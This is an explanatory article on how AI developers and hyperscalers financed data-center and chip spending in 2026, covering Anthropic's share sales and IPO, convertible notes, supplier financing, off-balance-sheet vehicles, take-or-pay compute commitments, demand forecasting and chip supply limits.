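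The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026) emphasizes the advertising figure because investors fear that chatbots will take business from Google's search engine. On this reading, the shares fell because AI threatens Alphabet's current income, regardless of how much it spends. Its cloud revenue, the revenue most closely tied to the new data centers, had more than doubled to $30.7 billion.

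A shortfall of $1.4 billion in one quarter cannot by itself explain one of the largest one-day losses of market value in US history. Investors must have changed their view of later years, though not necessarily by much. If a share is worth 20 times next year's cash flow, cutting expected long-term growth from 5% to about 4.3% lowers its price by 12.6%. Higher interest rates do not explain the fall, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped that day from 5.05% to 4.94%.

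Microsoft's shares had lost their evening gain by the next day's close, ending down 0.2%. *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) credits the initial rise to 48% growth in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when investors had hoped for about 45%. The average S&P 500 share, counting each company equally, rose 1.2% that day, so Microsoft lagged by 1.4 points and Alphabet by almost 14.

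The late deliveries that held down Microsoft's spending also hurt shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the neoclouds that rent capacity to it, which fell about 5% that evening. The same spending news can therefore help the buyer's shares and hurt its suppliers'.

Price moves like these show how investors revised their expectations within hours, and reflect only what investors had not already expected. When a company publishes its sales, profits and plans together, the moves cannot isolate the effect of spending. They also cannot show whether the spending will pay off, since a price can fall from too high to fair or from fair to too low. Three companies in one month are too few to establish that negative free cash flow was the cause.

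The falls in share price still affect companies that want to sell new shares. After a 7% drop, Meta would have to issue about 7.5% more shares to raise the same amount, leaving its existing shareholders with a smaller part of whatever the data centers eventually earn.

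## How capital reaches the developers

A company that sells new shares gives up a stake equal to the money it raises divided by its value after the sale. A $10 billion investment buys 16% of a company worth $61.5 billion after the sale, but only 1% of one worth $965 billion. Anthropic's valuation rose from the first figure to the second between March 2025 and May 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026).

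| Anthropic's share sales | Raised | Value afterwards | Part sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 (listing) | $117.6 billion | $1.52 trillion | 7.7% |

The November value includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, mainly to Amazon and its own staff. Cape Fear Advisors added up these shares from the final prospectus. Without them, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the listing price.

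Over these twenty months, the amount Anthropic raised at one time grew 34-fold, while the stake it sold each time stayed below 8%. Raising $65 billion in March 2025, when investors valued it at $58 billion before the new money, would have meant selling 53% of the company.

### Private rounds and listings

In a private round, a company negotiates a price with a small group of investors. The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led Anthropic's May 2026 round. Anthropic (2026) said the money would pay for safety research, more compute and wider sales. In a listing, a company sells shares to the public through banks called underwriters, and anyone can trade them afterwards.

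SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out AI computing capacity, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. The total reached $85.7 billion after the underwriters bought extra shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Anthropic's November listing grew in the same way, from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders who sold stock received the rest. Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares directly from the company.

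Richer companies have also sold stock to pay for AI. In June Alphabet completed a share sale that aimed to raise $85 billion for data centers and chips, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*.

Ordinary shareholders have little control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by the founders' company, that carries 50.1% of the ordinary votes. A trust can elect most of the directors. Shareholders who think Anthropic spends too much on training can't vote to stop it, though they can sell their shares.

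Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists the planned uses of the proceeds from Anthropic's November IPO as running costs, computing, staff and taxes on employee share awards. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The money serves partly as a reserve, since Anthropic has committed to pay for far more compute than it uses today.

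A company that depends on selling shares is in danger if the next sale raises too little. Anthropic raised $118 billion in November by selling 1.4 billion shares. At half the price, it would have raised $59 billion and still owed its suppliers the same amount. Companies that are still private face this risk too, including OpenAI, which raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

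### Notes that turn into shares

Amazon holds $6.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which it can convert into 1.84 billion shares. The companies fixed the number of shares in advance, so Amazon pays about $3.37 a share however high the price goes. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth $152.8 billion.

The seven suppliers in the November sale had instead promised a fixed number of dollars. Their $26 billion bought 313 million shares at $83, but would have bought 351 million at $74, the middle of the range Anthropic first proposed. At the higher price, the suppliers got 38 million fewer shares, while the value of Amazon's claim rose by $16.6 billion.

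These notes and similar instruments produced the $72.4 billion charge that made up most of Anthropic's reported loss in the first half of 2026. Until Amazon converts its notes, Anthropic counts them as a debt at their current value, so a rise in that value from $100 billion to $130 billion appears as a $30 billion loss. No cash leaves the company, which expects to settle most of the debt with shares. If Amazon had bought ordinary shares at the start, it would have made the same gain and Anthropic would have reported no loss on them.

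The charge has grown with Anthropic's valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. It still reflects a real cost, because Amazon's right to cheap shares leaves the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Mowshowitz suggests treating the notes as already converted, which captures that cost by counting Amazon's shares and ignores the paper loss.

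Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating pre-tax income in the second quarter, about twice its operating profit and mostly from its investments in Anthropic. Paper gains like these bring in no cash to build data centers, and Amazon's free cash flow over the year to June was −$7.6 billion.

These swings continue after the listing because Amazon's contract caps how much of Anthropic it can own, leaving notes convertible into 1.55 billion shares unconverted. A $10 rise in the share price during a quarter would reduce Anthropic's reported earnings by about $15 billion, and a $10 fall would increase them by the same amount.

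Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips designed with Google, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in Anthropic notes as rent for the chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash. It gives Broadcom a note in place of a quarterly payment, and the interest adds to the debt. The notes could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease, according to CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

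If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the contract, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and Broadcom may convert notes into shares at 85% of the market price, UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports. $1 billion of notes would convert into about 14 million shares at a market price of $83, or about 29 million at $40. A revenue shortfall would probably also lower the share price, so Anthropic would have to give up more shares for the same amount of debt.

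### When the supplier is also an investor

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's computing. Supplying that computing costs the cloud company $4 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Supplier | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | −10 | +10 |
| Payment for computing | +8 | −8 |
| Cost of supplying it | −4 | |
| **Change in cash** | **−6** | **+2** |
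| Reported revenue | +8 | 0 |
| Effect on operating profit | +4 | −8 |
| Value of shares received | +10 | |

The supplier reports $8 billion of sales and $4 billion of profit, although its cash has fallen by $6 billion. Accounting rules treat the developer's payment for computing as revenue and the supplier's $10 billion investment as the purchase of an asset, so the investment never reduces the supplier's operating profit. If stock-market investors value the supplier at 20 times its profit, the deal adds $80 billion to its market value. That makes sense only if the developer will buy the same amount every year without another investment.

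The supplier also takes on more risk. If the developer fails, its shares become worthless and the supplier ends up $6 billion worse off than before the deal. If an unrelated customer had bought the same computing with its own money and then failed, the supplier would have kept its $4 billion profit. If the developer's shares double in value, the supplier ends up $14 billion better off.

The economist Noah Smith, writing in Asia Times, distinguishes this kind of supplier financing from round-tripping, in which companies secretly agree to inflate each other's revenue. In supplier financing, the customer needs the product and uses it. But some of the demand may exist only because the supplier paid for it. If the developer in the example would have found only $5 billion elsewhere for computing, the investment created $3 billion of extra sales.

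Anthropic's suppliers could be funding only part of what it buys from them. Before the listing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more on certain conditions, while Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. If Anthropic spent all of Amazon's investment on those purchases, it would cover at most 30% of them. Google had invested $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, which would cover at most about 38% of the $114.5 billion or more that Anthropic had agreed to spend with it.

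AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock and to supply capacity worth more than $20 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. AMD's investment would therefore cover at most 25% of the price, and the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. This percentage does not measure how much of the spending is sound, because money from an outside investment fund is not customer demand either.

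Some supplier support involves no payment at first. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a September 2025 deal, worth $6.3 billion, in which Nvidia agreed to buy through early 2032 any data-center capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. This made CoreWeave's income more certain, so it could borrow more easily to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would have to pay if demand for AI computing weakened, when its chip sales would probably be falling too.

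Some investors quoted by Trustnet, including Ben Rogoff, a technology fund manager at Polar Capital, consider these deals necessary to speed construction and get past supply bottlenecks. A supplier that owns shares in its customer also has a reason to keep that customer supplied. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson says Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which offers similar help.

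Anthropic's interests only partly match those of its backers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and might favour their own products. It also warns that Broadcom's position as both supplier and financier could limit its access to computing. Certain defaults would make much of Anthropic's Broadcom lease due immediately and restrict its use of the $42 billion of notes to pay it, so this financing might be unavailable when Anthropic most needed it.

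Critics worry most about what the deals conceal. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, warns that they can inflate signs of demand and make revenue look more dependable than it is. According to Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game*, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, compared Nvidia's support for its customers to practices at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. The comparison goes too far for the deals described here, because Anthropic and its suppliers have published the main terms, whereas Enron hid its dealings. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) raises a more specific concern in its 2026 annual report, that companies could pledge the same asset to several lenders, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026).

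### Who lends, and what secures the loan

AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, CNA reports, and hyperscalers' bonds made up $279 billion of it. A hyperscaler repays its bonds from everything it earns. If an AI customer stopped renting computing capacity from Google, Google would still owe its bondholders and could pay them from advertising revenue. Its shareholders would bear the loss, and its bondholders would lose money only if the whole company failed to pay.

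A developer has less to offer lenders. Anthropic's borrowing consists mainly of Amazon's notes and a $15 billion bank credit line it can draw on as needed. Listing on a stock exchange may widen its choices. SpaceX obtained an investment-grade rating, the mark of a relatively safe borrower, and sold $25 billion of bonds soon after its own listing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Insurers and pension funds are major buyers of investment-grade bonds.

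For now, much of the borrowing for Anthropic goes through separate companies, usually called special-purpose vehicles, that exist only to own certain assets and rent them out. In a typical data-center deal, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), outside investors own most of the vehicle and a hyperscaler holds a minority stake. The vehicle borrows to build, and the hyperscaler signs a long lease whose rent repays the debt. Most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, although its promise to pay rent is much like a debt. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". Meta helped popularize the method, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

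| Type of debt | What normally repays it | Who bears the loss if the tenant leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bond | All of the company's income | The hyperscaler's shareholders |
| Vehicle that owns one data center | Rent from one tenant | The vehicle's owners, then its lenders, unless someone guarantees the rent |
| Loan secured on chips | Rent from the chips | The chip owner's shareholders, then the lender |
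| Private credit | Usually rent, through one of the two structures above | The lending fund's investors, after the owners |

Suppose a vehicle builds a $10 billion data center with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion of debt. If the only tenant leaves before the vehicle has repaid any debt, and the building then sells for $6.5 billion, the owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $1.5 billion. A lease that still binds a solvent tenant, or a guarantee from a stronger company, shifts some or all of that loss to the tenant or guarantor.

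Lenders can also lose money if the tenant never moves in. The rating agency S&P downgraded the bonds of the data-center company Edged Compute after power transmission delays pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028.

Google provides such a guarantee at five data centers that Anthropic will use. The developers, several of which began as cryptocurrency miners, issued more than $15 billion of bonds to build them. Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, is the official tenant, but Google has promised to cover the lease payments, according to Business Standard's *Google helps secure $35 billion funding for Anthropic data centres*. Bondholders therefore depend on both companies' ability to pay. Google could owe up to $44 billion if every tenant it backs this way defaulted, yet it records a liability of only $815 million, as The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance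 sheet* reports. Accounting rules let a guarantor record the guarantee's estimated value, which is much less than the maximum payout.

### Chips as collateral

The chips inside those five data centers belong to a different vehicle, which borrowed about $35 billion to buy them and rents them to Anthropic. The Decoder explains that Anthropic lacked the credit rating to borrow that much itself, and that Google and Broadcom did not want the hardware on their own books.

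The vehicle borrowed about $6 billion from banks and $24 billion from other investors, and Broadcom agreed to step in if Anthropic's payments fell short. It borrowed another $4.5 billion without that backing, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the $24 billion. The lenders of that $4.5 billion would take losses before the others. Some investors turned it down because Anthropic had not shown them its accounts in detail, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*.

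In October 2026 Broadcom announced a second vehicle for Anthropic, with $63 billion of financing. About $43.5 billion of it is senior debt, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). The investment firm Blackstone committed to provide the junior debt, which the vehicle repays after the senior debt. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference.

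If Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle owed $60 billion, about $41 billion of it senior debt, Broadcom's promise would start at a sale price of $43.5 billion.

| Sale price of the equipment | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | nothing | nothing | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | $23.5 billion | nothing | at least $16 billion |
| nothing | $43.5 billion | nothing | at least $16 billion |

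The last row matches the maximum liability of about $43 billion reported for Broadcom. The senior lenders in effect rely on Broadcom to pay, while the junior lenders depend on Anthropic and on the resale value of the chips. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA thinks Google-designed chips are harder to rent to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

CoreWeave and other neoclouds also borrow directly against chips. Chicago Booth counted about $35 billion of such loans. CoreWeave expects its next loan to cover more than 90% of the spending it helps fund, which leaves little of the company's own money to absorb a loss.

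Whether the lender loses money depends on when the tenant leaves. Suppose a neocloud borrows 90% of the price of its chips and repays the debt evenly over five years. If resale prices fall in step with the recent improvement in new chips, the chips lose a third of their value each year. If the tenant left after two years, the neocloud would owe 54% of the original price and the chips would sell for 45%. The lender would lose a sixth of what it is owed, and the neocloud's shareholders would lose everything they put into the chips. After four years, the chips would be worth slightly more than the remaining debt. A shortage that kept old chips expensive, like the one in early 2026, would protect the lender even after two years.

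### Private credit and shared risks

Private credit means loans that investment funds make directly, without a bank or a public bond sale. The funds raise their money from insurers, pension funds and other large investors. Chicago Booth's tally puts private credit for AI at roughly $200 billion, but this is its author's own estimate, and little data on the market is public. Private-credit funds hold much of the debt of special-purpose vehicles, so losses in those vehicles would reach the people whose savings the funds manage. Banks could also lose money, because they provide funding lines to the vehicles.

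Van Nieuwerburgh has warned that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Broadcom's exposure to Anthropic shows how this can happen. Broadcom guarantees up to $29 billion on the first Anthropic chip vehicle and about $43 billion on the second. It also owns $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of its notes, and expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027. These sums overlap and would not all fall due together, and the guarantees shrink as Anthropic pays its rent. But if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could lose money on the guarantees, shares, notes and sales to Anthropic at the same time.

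An investor may not notice the same overlap in its own holdings. Chicago Booth (2026), in a working paper on AI infrastructure debt, notes that an institution can look diversified because it owns technology shares, private credit and data-center debt, although all of them depend on demand for AI computing. A pension fund might own Broadcom's shares, junior notes from a chip vehicle and bonds from one of the data centers that house the chips, and all three investments would depend on Anthropic paying its rent.

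## Orders placed years ahead

The rent that repays these loans comes from contracts Anthropic signed long before it could use the capacity. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in West Virginia that Nscale, a London neocloud, will open late in 2027.

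When capacity takes a long time to arrive, current sales are a poor guide to how much to order. If demand grows by a factor of G each year and capacity takes L years to arrive, a developer needs G^L times its present capacity. With an 18-month wait, it needs 5.2 times as much if demand triples every year and 2.8 times as much if demand doubles. A developer that expects tripling and gets doubling ends up with nearly twice the capacity it needs. If capacity arrived in three months, the same mistake would leave it with only 11% too much.

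Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Amodei called this range of possible needs a "cone of uncertainty" at a conference in December 2025. Anthropic was then running out of compute because its coding tool, Claude Code, had become so popular, and it had to limit free use and raise some prices. It has since signed dozens of contracts. It expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027.

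### Fixed costs and customers who can leave

Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer owes a minimum payment even if it uses less. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay any shortfall at the end, so if it had used only $80 billion of computing by then, it would owe the other $30 billion. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract.

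Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has, according to *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, were about $265.6 billion according to Tom's Hardware, or about 25 times as much.

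Anthropic's customers can leave, but so far they have been spending more. Anthropic could also lose revenue without losing customers. If it had cut prices by 30% in the third quarter and usage had stayed the same, its compute bill would have taken 83 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 58. To reduce the mismatch, Anthropic offers discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years.

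Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is more flexible. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, according to which Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Later agreements raised the payment to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can leave if demand is lower than expected, but SpaceX, which trains its own Grok models at the same sites, could also take the capacity back.

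### What each total for Anthropic counts

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $895 billion. They differ in date, in which contracts they include and in how they treat payments Anthropic might avoid. The table compares the figures from a September draft of the prospectus, reported by CNA, with those Tom's Hardware collected from the public filing of October 26.

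| Supplier | September draft ($ billion) | October filing ($ billion) | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161.2 | 161.2 | Only after a default |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| SpaceX/xAI | 84.5 | 120.5 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
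| Nscale | – | 44.6 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda (a neocloud) | – | 41.3 | Partly, if Lambda cannot secure its site in time |
| AMD | 20 | 20 | Only if AMD breaks the contract |
| Google-designed chips expected in 2028–2031 | – | 125–150 | Payment depends on delivery |
| **Total** | **518** | **782–807** | |

The $518 billion is the sum of the September column, including the SpaceX deal that Anthropic can cancel. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $414 billion, or 80%, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

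The $417 billion covers agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which summarizes a Fortune report. Adding the $125–150 billion of capacity expected in 2028–2031 gives another published total, $542–567 billion.

The "over $600 billion" figure comes from The Wall Street Journal's reading of an October draft, as relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026). Some headlines gave $750 billion by adding $150 billion of deals then under negotiation. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts in the public filing, close to the $637 billion total of the first seven rows in the October column. About 70% of the $630 billion was non-cancelable, which gives the $441 billion.

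The total of about $800 billion also includes AMD and the Google-designed chips that Anthropic expects but has not fully committed to buy. MarketWatch's figure of up to $807 billion matches the top of this range. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that the figure mixes firm commitments with potential spending, so it does not measure what Anthropic must pay.

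Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion in commitments on November 2. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. That leaves about $682 billion of firmer commitments. The total covers contracts missing from the table, probably including a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack. It excludes $150–175 billion of possible payments under agreements with no fixed dollar amount, according to The National Law Review.

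Anthropic's orders require payments of about $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, roughly its annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of $105 billion a year. If compute kept costing 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $181 billion of revenue a year to cover that average. It projects $190–200 billion for 2028, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. The orders therefore fit its forecast, but Anthropic could not afford them for long on today's revenue of $68 billion a year without new capital.

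### OpenAI and Alphabet

During 2026, OpenAI raised its projected compute spending through 2030 from about $600 billion to about $750 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*. A presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal put the figure at $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the higher figure covers "compute and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

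These are spending forecasts, while OpenAI's signed contracts total about $730 billion. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a German stock-market article, lists about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon, $22 billion with CoreWeave and $20 billion with the chipmaker Cerebras. Many of these amounts are upper limits. Adding the contracts to the forecast would count much of the same spending twice. The contracts and the forecast also don't cover the same years, since the Oracle contract starts in 2027 and runs for about five years.

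OpenAI's contracts are worth more than 14 times its annualized revenue of about $50 billion, and Anthropic's are worth about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Both companies are relying on very fast growth. OpenAI expects its revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, an average of 77% a year.

Alphabet's commitments are larger still, but it has a profitable advertising business to help pay for them. At the end of September, it had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations, according to udn. Together they equal about two years of its revenue. The total covers everything Alphabet has agreed to buy, so it also overstates its commitments to AI.

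### From one company's order to another's investment

A developer's commitment becomes part of its supplier's order backlog, the sales the supplier has under contract but has not yet delivered. Google Cloud's backlog reached $561 billion at the end of September. Alphabet expects to turn more than 55% of it into revenue within 24 months, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). That would average at least $154 billion a year, compared with $123 billion at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google could account for up to a fifth of the backlog.

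Suppliers use their backlogs to justify their own investments. OpenAI's contract may make up 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog. Oracle is building 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and raised $20 billion in November, half in shares and half in debt, then called the contract fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. 鲍 and 张 report in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that the neocloud CoreWeave had a backlog of about $104 billion at the end of June and free cash flow of −$5.7 billion for the quarter. CoreWeave has to pay for its chips and buildings before it can collect most of its backlog.

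Anthropic agreed to pay about $45 billion over six years for the first of three buildings at Nscale's West Virginia campus. The building will supply 460 of the site's 1,350 megawatts. The full campus and its power plant will cost $71 billion, including $47 billion for AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*. If the first building costs the same per megawatt as the whole site, it will cost about $24 billion. Anthropic's rent of $7.5 billion a year would cover that in a little over three years, not counting electricity, staff and interest.

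The same demand therefore appears in Anthropic's commitments, Nscale's backlog and the chipmaker's order book. Adding them together would count it three times, although all three depend on one forecast of how much people will use Claude. Early agreements can also fall through. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the West Virginia site in March, then withdrew, and Anthropic took its place.

A supplier's shares can fall when investors doubt a customer's forecast, even if no contract has changed. On December 4, 2026, investors reacted to a report that OpenAI's growth had stalled and its annualized revenue was almost 20% below its internal plan. Oracle's shares fell 9.4%, CoreWeave's 12.2% and Cerebras' 17.7%. Cerebras had the most to lose, because its OpenAI contract is worth almost 40 times its 2025 revenue.

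### The cost of a wrong forecast

On the podcast, Amodei used simplified numbers to explain how such a forecast affects profit. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute, half for research and half for serving customers. Each dollar of serving compute brings in $3, so the company takes in $150 billion and makes a $50 billion profit. The table extends his example to a developer that orders half or twice as much compute while customers still want $150 billion worth of service. It leaves out staff and other costs.

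| Compute ordered | Used to serve customers | Left for research | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, all for customers | $50 billion | nothing | $150 billion | $100 billion |
| $50 billion, half for research | $25 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $200 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion | −$50 billion |

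A developer that orders too few chips can report a large profit while doing no research on its next model. If it keeps doing that research, it turns away half its customers. A developer that orders too many loses money, but it can use the extra chips for research and may get a better model. Amodei concluded that companies in this industry profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it.

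Economists study this kind of choice as the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The most profitable order is large enough to cover demand with probability

u ÷ (u + o)

where u is the profit lost on each unit the seller is short and o is the cost of each unit left over. In Amodei's example, a missing dollar of serving compute loses $2 of profit and an idle dollar wastes $1. The developer should then order enough to meet demand in two cases out of three. If it could always buy more at short notice for 50% extra, being short would cost only 50 cents per dollar of compute, and it should order enough for just one case in three. High profit margins and scarce short-term capacity therefore both encourage large orders.

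This formula assumes the company can survive a loss, and Amodei's main concern was that it might not. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he had ordered $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, the company would have gone bankrupt even with $800 billion of revenue. The gap of $200 billion a year would have been more than six times what Anthropic raised that month.

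His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a rival might order the full trillion. Amodei accepted that the rival would gain something but thought it might go bankrupt first. He said Anthropic had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds", though not for another full year of tenfold growth.

Revenue then grew even faster than that. By the third quarter it was running at $68 billion a year, nearly seven times the January figure. Sacra reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in a quarter, and that the company blamed this mainly on the $5 billion of short-term compute it had to buy because it had ordered too little. But revenue growth had also slowed to 47% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If Anthropic had ordered enough compute for another year of tenfold growth and revenue had kept growing at the slower pace, it would have had about twice the compute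 it needed at the end of that year.

### Why orders can fall while demand grows

A company that already has enough capacity for its customers orders more only if it expects demand to rise. Its investment therefore depends on the expected increase in demand, a relationship that economists call the accelerator principle:

orders = expected demand − existing capacity + replacements

Suppose demand and capacity are both 100 units and the company expects demand to triple. It needs 300 units, so it orders 200. If it lowers its forecast to a doubling, it needs 200 units and orders 100. Its orders halve even though it still expects demand to double.

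Orders depend on how many units demand will grow by, so slower percentage growth doesn't always reduce them. The next table leaves out replacements and assumes that every forecast is correct.

| Year | Demand and capacity | Expected demand next year | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| 3 | 600 | 900 | 300 |
| 4 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |

Capacity growth slows every year, but orders fall only in the fourth year, by two thirds. If the company also replaces a fifth of its capacity each year, orders fall by one third that year, from 420 to 280.

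A wrong forecast can have a larger effect. If the company orders 200 units in the first year and demand only doubles, it has 300 units and needs 200. Even if it expects demand to grow by half the following year, it already has enough units and orders only replacements. Under a take-or-pay contract, it also pays for the 100 idle units in the meantime. Its suppliers are still building earlier orders, so they may not notice the drop in orders until they look for new contracts.

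Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, expects the company to add seven gigawatts of capacity over the next few years and to have more than ten by the end of fiscal 2028, udn reports. Oracle plans for its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then decline. Its equipment suppliers would then get fewer orders, while Oracle would have more capacity to rent out than ever.

Amodei thinks the industry's compute is growing about threefold a year, but that even an economy transformed by AI might grow only 10–20% a year. When compute triples in a year, builders add two units for every unit already in use. If compute grew by only 15%, they would add 0.15 units for every unit in use, plus about 0.2 to replace old chips, assuming chips last five years.

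## Limits set by chips, memory and construction

A developer with more money can outbid its rivals for the existing supply of chips, but increasing that supply takes years. A chip factory begun at the end of 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. Until then, training runs depend on factories already built or under construction.

### From lithography machine to data center

Chipmaking relies on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto thin silicon discs called wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the biggest supplier of chipmaking equipment. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, sold for about $270 million each in the third quarter of 2026, judging by figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and by 30% again in 2028,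 or 69% in all. It still expects to fall short of demand in both years, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). The first phase of its new site in Eindhoven will not be ready until 2029, so ASML is relying partly on faster models and upgrades to machines already in use.

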